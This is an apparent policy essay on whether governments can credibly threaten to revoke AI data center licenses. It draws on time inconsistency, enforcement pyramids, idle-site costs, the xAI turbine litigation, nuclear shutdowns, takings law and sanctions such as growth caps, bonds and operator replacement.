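*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where a government would rather nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never pay for levees. But people know it will protect the houses once they are there, so they build, and the government then pays for levees. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, yet it ends up with both the houses and the cost of protecting them. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that is best when the government announces it stops being best once people have acted.

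Kydland and Prescott show the problem with two periods. Society's welfare depends on private decisions (x) and government policies (π) in each:

welfare = S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

In the second period, the government picks the policy π₂ that gives the highest welfare and treats people's first-period decisions, x₁, as settled. But those decisions depended on the policy people expected. A government that ignores this link makes the best choice at each moment but gets a worse result than one that could bind itself in advance.

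For a data center, x₁ is how carefully a company follows its license conditions, and π₂ is how the regulator responds to a violation. Refusing a license before construction does little harm. Once the site serves a hundred million people, the regulator will nearly always prefer a fine to revoking the license, and a company that foresees this has less reason to comply.

The usual solution is a rule that later officials can't easily drop. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, rules work because they make a government's announcements credible. Kydland and Prescott also give the encouraging example of patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain if anyone could copy it, yet governments still honor patents because the law fixes their term. A licensing law could likewise list violations that lead to automatic suspension. The list would be hard to write because it would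 have to cover both a secret training run and a clerk's mistake in the chip register. A legislature could also amend the law as soon as it caused harm.

Even a small chance of losing the license can matter to a data center's owner. A 2% chance of losing a $50 billion site is an expected loss of $1 billion, more than most fines. The real loss would be smaller, because the owner could sell the chips, and a company with powerful friends may think the chance of revocation is much closer to zero than to 2%.

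### A ladder of sanctions

Regulators often have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a license. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argues that this leaves them weak because the sanction, such as taking a television station off the air, is too drastic for all but the most extraordinary offenses. He proposes an "enforcement pyramid", an idea he later developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. The regulator begins with persuasion and, only if the company keeps cheating, moves up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and suspension to revocation. It forgives a company that reforms.

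Braithwaite thinks that companies cooperate at the bottom of the pyramid because they know how severely the regulator could punish them, and that removing the harshest sanctions would make persuasion less effective. He offers this tentatively, as an idea to test.

The pyramid suits slow offenses, such as poor record keeping or a badly guarded building, but it is too slow for a forbidden training run, which could finish at a large site before the warning letter arrived. A license would therefore need a separate power to halt a suspicious job at once, whatever punishment the regulator later chose. Halting one job is also a much easier decision than closing a site. US officials restricted new AI models within days in 2026, but they left the companies' existing services running.

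### What a day of idleness costs

In August 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, two-thirds of it for servers that last five years:

$50 billion × 2/3 ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $18 million a day

The servers lose this value whether or not they run. The lost revenue is larger than this depreciation. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle reportedly covers 4.5 gigawatts for five years, or about $37 million per gigawatt per day. The two figures overlap, because the rent has to cover the cost of the servers, and neither includes the harm to users.

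Fines under AI law are tiny compared with the loss from idling a large data center. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and up to $3 million for later ones. An idle gigawatt site loses $1 million in value in about 80 minutes.

| Sanction | Cost to the operator of a one-gigawatt site |
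|---|---|
| RAISE Act fine, first violation | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act fine, later violation | Up to $3 million |
| One idle day | $18 million |
| 30 idle days | $550 million |
| Two idle years | $13 billion |

If a regulator's main options are a fine the company would hardly notice and a shutdown that would make headlines, it has almost no moderate penalties. It could add larger fines or idle a small part of the site.

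A long suspension is also harsher for data centers than for older industries, because servers have short useful lives. Two idle years use up 5% of a nuclear reactor's 40-year license but 40% of a server's five-year life, and by the end of the suspension the operator's competitors own faster servers.

### Chip plants in China

The United States has already withdrawn a valuable approval from plants worth many billions of dollars. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix produce a large share of their chips in China with American equipment. From 2023 they held validated end user (VEU) status for importing this equipment. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the status would end on December 31.

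The plants kept running. In the same announcement, BIS said it intended to license what they needed to continue operating, but not expansions or upgrades. It expected the change to produce about 1,000 more license applications a year. In late December, Reuters reported that the government had instead given both companies an annual license for 2026.

BIS described the old status as a loophole that put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. It hadn't accused either company of breaking its conditions, so the case shows that a government will change the terms of an approval, but not that it will punish a violation. The decision also mainly hurt two foreign companies and their plants in a rival country, which made it easy for Washington. Even so, the government chose a yearly license over a shutdown, which gave it more power than before because both companies now had to apply again every year.

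### xAI's gas turbines

In the United States, by contrast, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, powered its first Colossus data center in Memphis partly with gas turbines. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company ran as many as 35 of them for months before Shelby County's health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one that December, the Tri-State Defender reported. The company told the television station WREG that it had already retired the temporary turbines and ran only those the permit allowed.

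By then xAI was installing more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, the largest AI site in the world by November 2026. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, found from the regulator's emails that the number without permits had reached 59 by July. Mississippi's permit board approved a permit for the plant, but the NAACP appealed, partly because the board had not required xAI to offset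 its pollution with cuts elsewhere.

The federal government sided with xAI in the air pollution suit. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss it, calling the data center "critical to the economy" and necessary for the military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). Daly and Condon note that Elon Musk was the largest donor to President Trump's campaign. Mississippi joined the request (Stan, 2026, *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*). In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its Grok model to choose targets in a continuing conflict (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*).

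The courts have not accepted these arguments so far. On October 19 a federal judge ruled that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the NAACP. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it had that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that Mississippi's opinion didn't bind the court, Stan writes. These rulings let the case continue but did not shut down any turbines.

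Mississippi's regulator thought the law allowed the turbines and had told the company so, so this was not simply a refusal to enforce the law. But events closely followed the flood-plain pattern, with the company building first and getting permits later. By the time a court considered the case, the government depended on the site and was arguing that closing it would harm the country. A licensee could protect itself in the same way by signing defense contracts early.

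The possible penalty is also too small to change the company's decision. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total could reach about $3.4 million a day. Leaving 495 megawatts of servers idle would cost about $9 million a day, so running the turbines and paying the fine would be cheaper than waiting for a permit.

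Private plaintiffs kept the case going against the wishes of both governments, which is its most useful lesson for a licensing law. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and a licensing law could let outsiders sue licensees. Outsiders would have trouble finding violations, though, because a forbidden training run looks like any other work from outside the data center, whereas anyone can photograph turbines from a small plane.

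### Two American nuclear plants

In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down Peach Bottom, its two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, after inspectors learned that control room operators slept on duty. The first reactor didn't restart until 1989, after the company had replaced its senior managers and retrained its operators. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, far less than the value of two years of lost output.

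Several things made that order easier to issue than one closing an AI site would be. The violation was simple, embarrassing and indefensible. Philadelphia Electric belonged to a regional power pool, so other plants could replace the electricity, at a higher price. The NRC also suspended operation without revoking the license, and told the company what to fix.

In 2001 the same regulator, the NRC, hesitated to shut down a reactor. It had found that certain reactors could develop dangerous cracks around the nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and it asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refueling stop planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid had eaten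 through about 15 centimeters of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this and said the staff had judged the risk acceptable on the evidence they had. Both accounts are worrying for data center regulation. By these accounts, officials delayed a shutdown either largely to protect a few weeks of one plant's income or because the evidence was uncertain, and evidence about what chips are computing will often be uncertain too.

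The Davis-Besse shutdown was delayed 47 days, from December 31 to February 16. In that time, the largest AI site of November 2026 could complete nearly six training runs of 10^27 FLOP, the cap in Aguirre's plan. Davis-Besse reopened with a new lid after two years, but repairing a data center would not undo the training runs it had already finished.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany shows that a government can close all of an industry's plants if it is willing to pay. In late 2010, it extended the lives of its 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident happened in Japan three months later. The German government shut the oldest reactors almost immediately. In the summer of 2011, parliament passed a law that permanently closed eight reactors and set end dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

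The utilities sued. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit and ruled that it was not an expropriation, but said the state owed the companies compensation for some of the electricity they had lost the right to produce and for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, also brought an international claim under the Energy Charter Treaty for more than €4 billion. In 2021 the government settled all these disputes for about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.4 billion.

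The final bill was modest for the closure of a national industry. Most of it compensated the companies for electricity that a 2002 phase-out law had allotted to them but that they could no longer produce. Only about €140 million was for investments made during the few months when the law gave them more time. A licensing body that loosened its conditions one year and tightened them the next could also owe companies for what they had spent in between. AI companies spend much faster than utilities, so the bill for even a few months of investment could be far larger than it was in Germany.

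The main difference from revoking a data center's license is that the owners of Germany's reactors had done nothing wrong. A company that loses its license for secretly training a forbidden model would have a much weaker claim to compensation. Germany also had ten years to replace most of the power, while an AI regulator might have to act in a day.

### Threats that leave no record

These cases are not a fair sample, because people mostly remember those in which the threat failed or the government had to carry it out. When a threat works, the company complies and the plant keeps running, so the case gets little attention.

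Research on regulators has the same difficulty. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that Braithwaite calls "Benign Big Guns". They had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping work on oil rigs, and hardly ever used them. Companies may have obeyed because they feared these powers, or ignored the agencies because they knew the powers wouldn't be used. Braithwaite says the data can't show how effective the agencies were.

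Regulators sometimes succeed without issuing a formal order, and some of these successes leave evidence. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not ordered the shutdown but was pressing the company to improve. A count of formal shutdown orders would miss this episode. To show whether data center licenses worked, a regulator would have to publish its warnings and the changes companies made in response, because a long period without revocations would be weak evidence by itself.

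### Hearings, compensation and treaties

American law makes revocation slow unless there is an emergency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must give a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it suspends or revokes a license, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The Constitution's due process guarantee also entitles the licensee to a hearing, but not always beforehand. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court let inspectors close dangerous coal mines at once as long as the owners got a prompt hearing afterward. A data center law could likewise let an inspector stop suspicious work immediately and give the company a hearing before a judge within days.

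A government can lose in court if it orders a plant closed without first hearing the operator. German courts held that the March 2011 order closing RWE's Biblis nuclear plant was unlawful, partly for this reason.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have mostly decided this by weighing how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. An operator that accepted a license with written conditions would find it hard to argue that it never expected to lose the license for breaking them.

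Owners who built before the law required a license would have a better argument, but even they might lose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. The chips would also keep some value, because the owner could sell them to a licensed site or use them in small clusters. Lawmakers could lower the risk further by giving existing sites a few years to qualify.

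Foreign investors may also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, which let them take a government to international arbitration. Tribunals usually award money rather than restore the license, so a treaty makes revocation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Vattenfall's claim is a warning for European countries that host foreign-owned data centers. The United States is less exposed because it has fewer such treaties with rich countries.

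### When lenders depend on the license

If a data center was built with borrowed money, revoking its license could also hurt its lenders. If lenders put up $30 billion of the $50 billion for a site at 7% interest, the owner owes them $5.8 million a day in interest whether or not the chips run. A company with large profits elsewhere could pay this for a while, but a specialist cloud company with one big tenant probably couldn't.

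Sometimes the lenders and investors have more at stake in the building than the company that uses it does. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a joint venture worth about $27 billion, mostly funded with bonds. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%, and Meta rents the site. If a regulator closed it because of something Meta did, lenders and investors with no control over Meta's engineers could bear much of the loss, depending on what Meta had guaranteed.

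The same banks and funds lend to many data centers. After the first revocation, they would all see that a license can be lost and would charge more for their other data center loans. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to global financial risks and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Such financing makes stress in one area more likely to spread, so a finance ministry might well ask a regulator to wait for calmer markets. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on financial markets, but they think the danger from superintelligence outweighs them.

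Banking supervision has long had this problem, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses it as a standard example of the theory. Governments promise not to rescue reckless banks and then rescue them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, US law insured deposits only up to $250,000, but the government protected all of the bank's deposits within three days.

Lenders can also help a regulator. If a loan contract treated a serious license violation as a default, the lender would have its own reason to watch the borrower. Lenders would be most careful if they expected to lose money after a violation, so a license should say plainly that the government won't compensate them. They could still doubt that the government would keep that promise in a crisis.

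### Sanctions that keep the service running

The most promising remedies hurt the company without cutting off its users. The simplest is to stop a site from growing. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank went on serving its customers but had to turn away business, and the Federal Reserve lifted the limit only in June 2025, after the bank had rebuilt its controls. A regulator could likewise forbid a licensee to install new chips. Existing chips would keep running, but the ban would hurt AI companies within months because they buy chips constantly. The November 2026 export rule uses a similar threat against foreign data centers.

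Sealing part of a site is harsher. Switching off a tenth of a one-gigawatt site would cost the owner about $1.8 million a day, and the regulator could seal another tenth each week until the company complied. The rest of the site could still do forbidden work, since even 1% of the largest site could exceed the MIRI limit in less than a day. If the violation was illegal training, cutting the fast links between groups of chips would make more sense, because the site could still serve many of its users but could hardly train.

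Replacing the operator has worked well in banking. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) closed about 500 American banks in the years after the 2008 crisis. It typically took over a bank on a Friday and reopened the branches by Monday, often under a new owner. The old owners lost their investment but insured depositors kept their money, which makes the threat to replace an operator easy to believe.

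In a smaller case, from broadcasting, a federal court in 1969 took away the license of WLBT, a Mississippi television station that had discriminated against Black viewers. The regulator had twice sided with the owner. A nonprofit group ran the station from 1971 while applicants competed for the license, so the punishment Braithwaite considers nearly impossible didn't require taking the station off the air.

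A replacement operator would be harder to find for an AI site, because few companies can run 500,000 accelerators and most of them compete with the company that lost its license. Replacing the operator works best where the operator and the developer are separate companies. If Oracle broke the rules at Abilene, for example, another cloud company could take over the machines and keep running OpenAI's models. If OpenAI broke the rules, the new operator would need the right to run those models without OpenAI's consent, and the license would have to grant that right in advance.

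A company could also post a bond before it opened the site and lose the money if it broke the rules. American coal companies have to guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine. This has worked reasonably well where an insurer or a bank held the money. But some states let large companies simply promise to pay, and when three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. A data center bond should therefore be cash or a guarantee from a company that doesn't also lend to the site. A bond of $550 million, equal to the cost of 30 idle days, would be about 1% of what a gigawatt site costs. Taking it would harm no users, so a regulator would have little reason to hesitate.

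With short license terms, a regulator could let a license run out instead of revoking it, but such terms have a mixed record. For decades, American broadcasters had to renew their licenses every three years, and the regulator almost never refused. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licensee that applies for renewal on time can usually keep operating until the agency decides, so a company could stay open past a short term by contesting the renewal. Investors may also treat a refusal as a seizure. Mexico declined to renew the one-year permit of a Spanish-owned waste site in 1998, and the tribunal in the *Tecmed* case later ruled that this was an expropriation and ordered Mexico to pay about $5.5 million.

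A one-year license term would also make it very hard to borrow against servers that take five years to earn back their cost. A license could instead cover one generation of servers and require a new approval before the owner replaced them. By then the old servers would have lost most of their value, so refusing to approve replacements would waste far less than closing a new site.

All of these sanctions are easier to use if users can switch to another provider. When nearly 30 British energy suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022, the regulator moved more than two million households to other companies without interrupting their supply, and spread the cost over everyone's bills. Electricity is the same whoever sells it, but a hospital that has built its software around Claude can't quickly switch to Gemini. Anthropic can already move its own work among several clouds, so closing one of its suppliers'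 sites might only slow its service. A regulator could require every large developer to be able to move its work this way, and to test the process once a year.

Keeping enough chips idle to replace the largest site would cost about $46 billion at mid-2025 prices. Developers already have a cheaper reserve, because they use about half of their computing for research. A license could require them to switch research chips to serving users whenever the regulator closed a site. Users would notice little, and the developer would lose the research computing that a concentration limit is meant to restrain.
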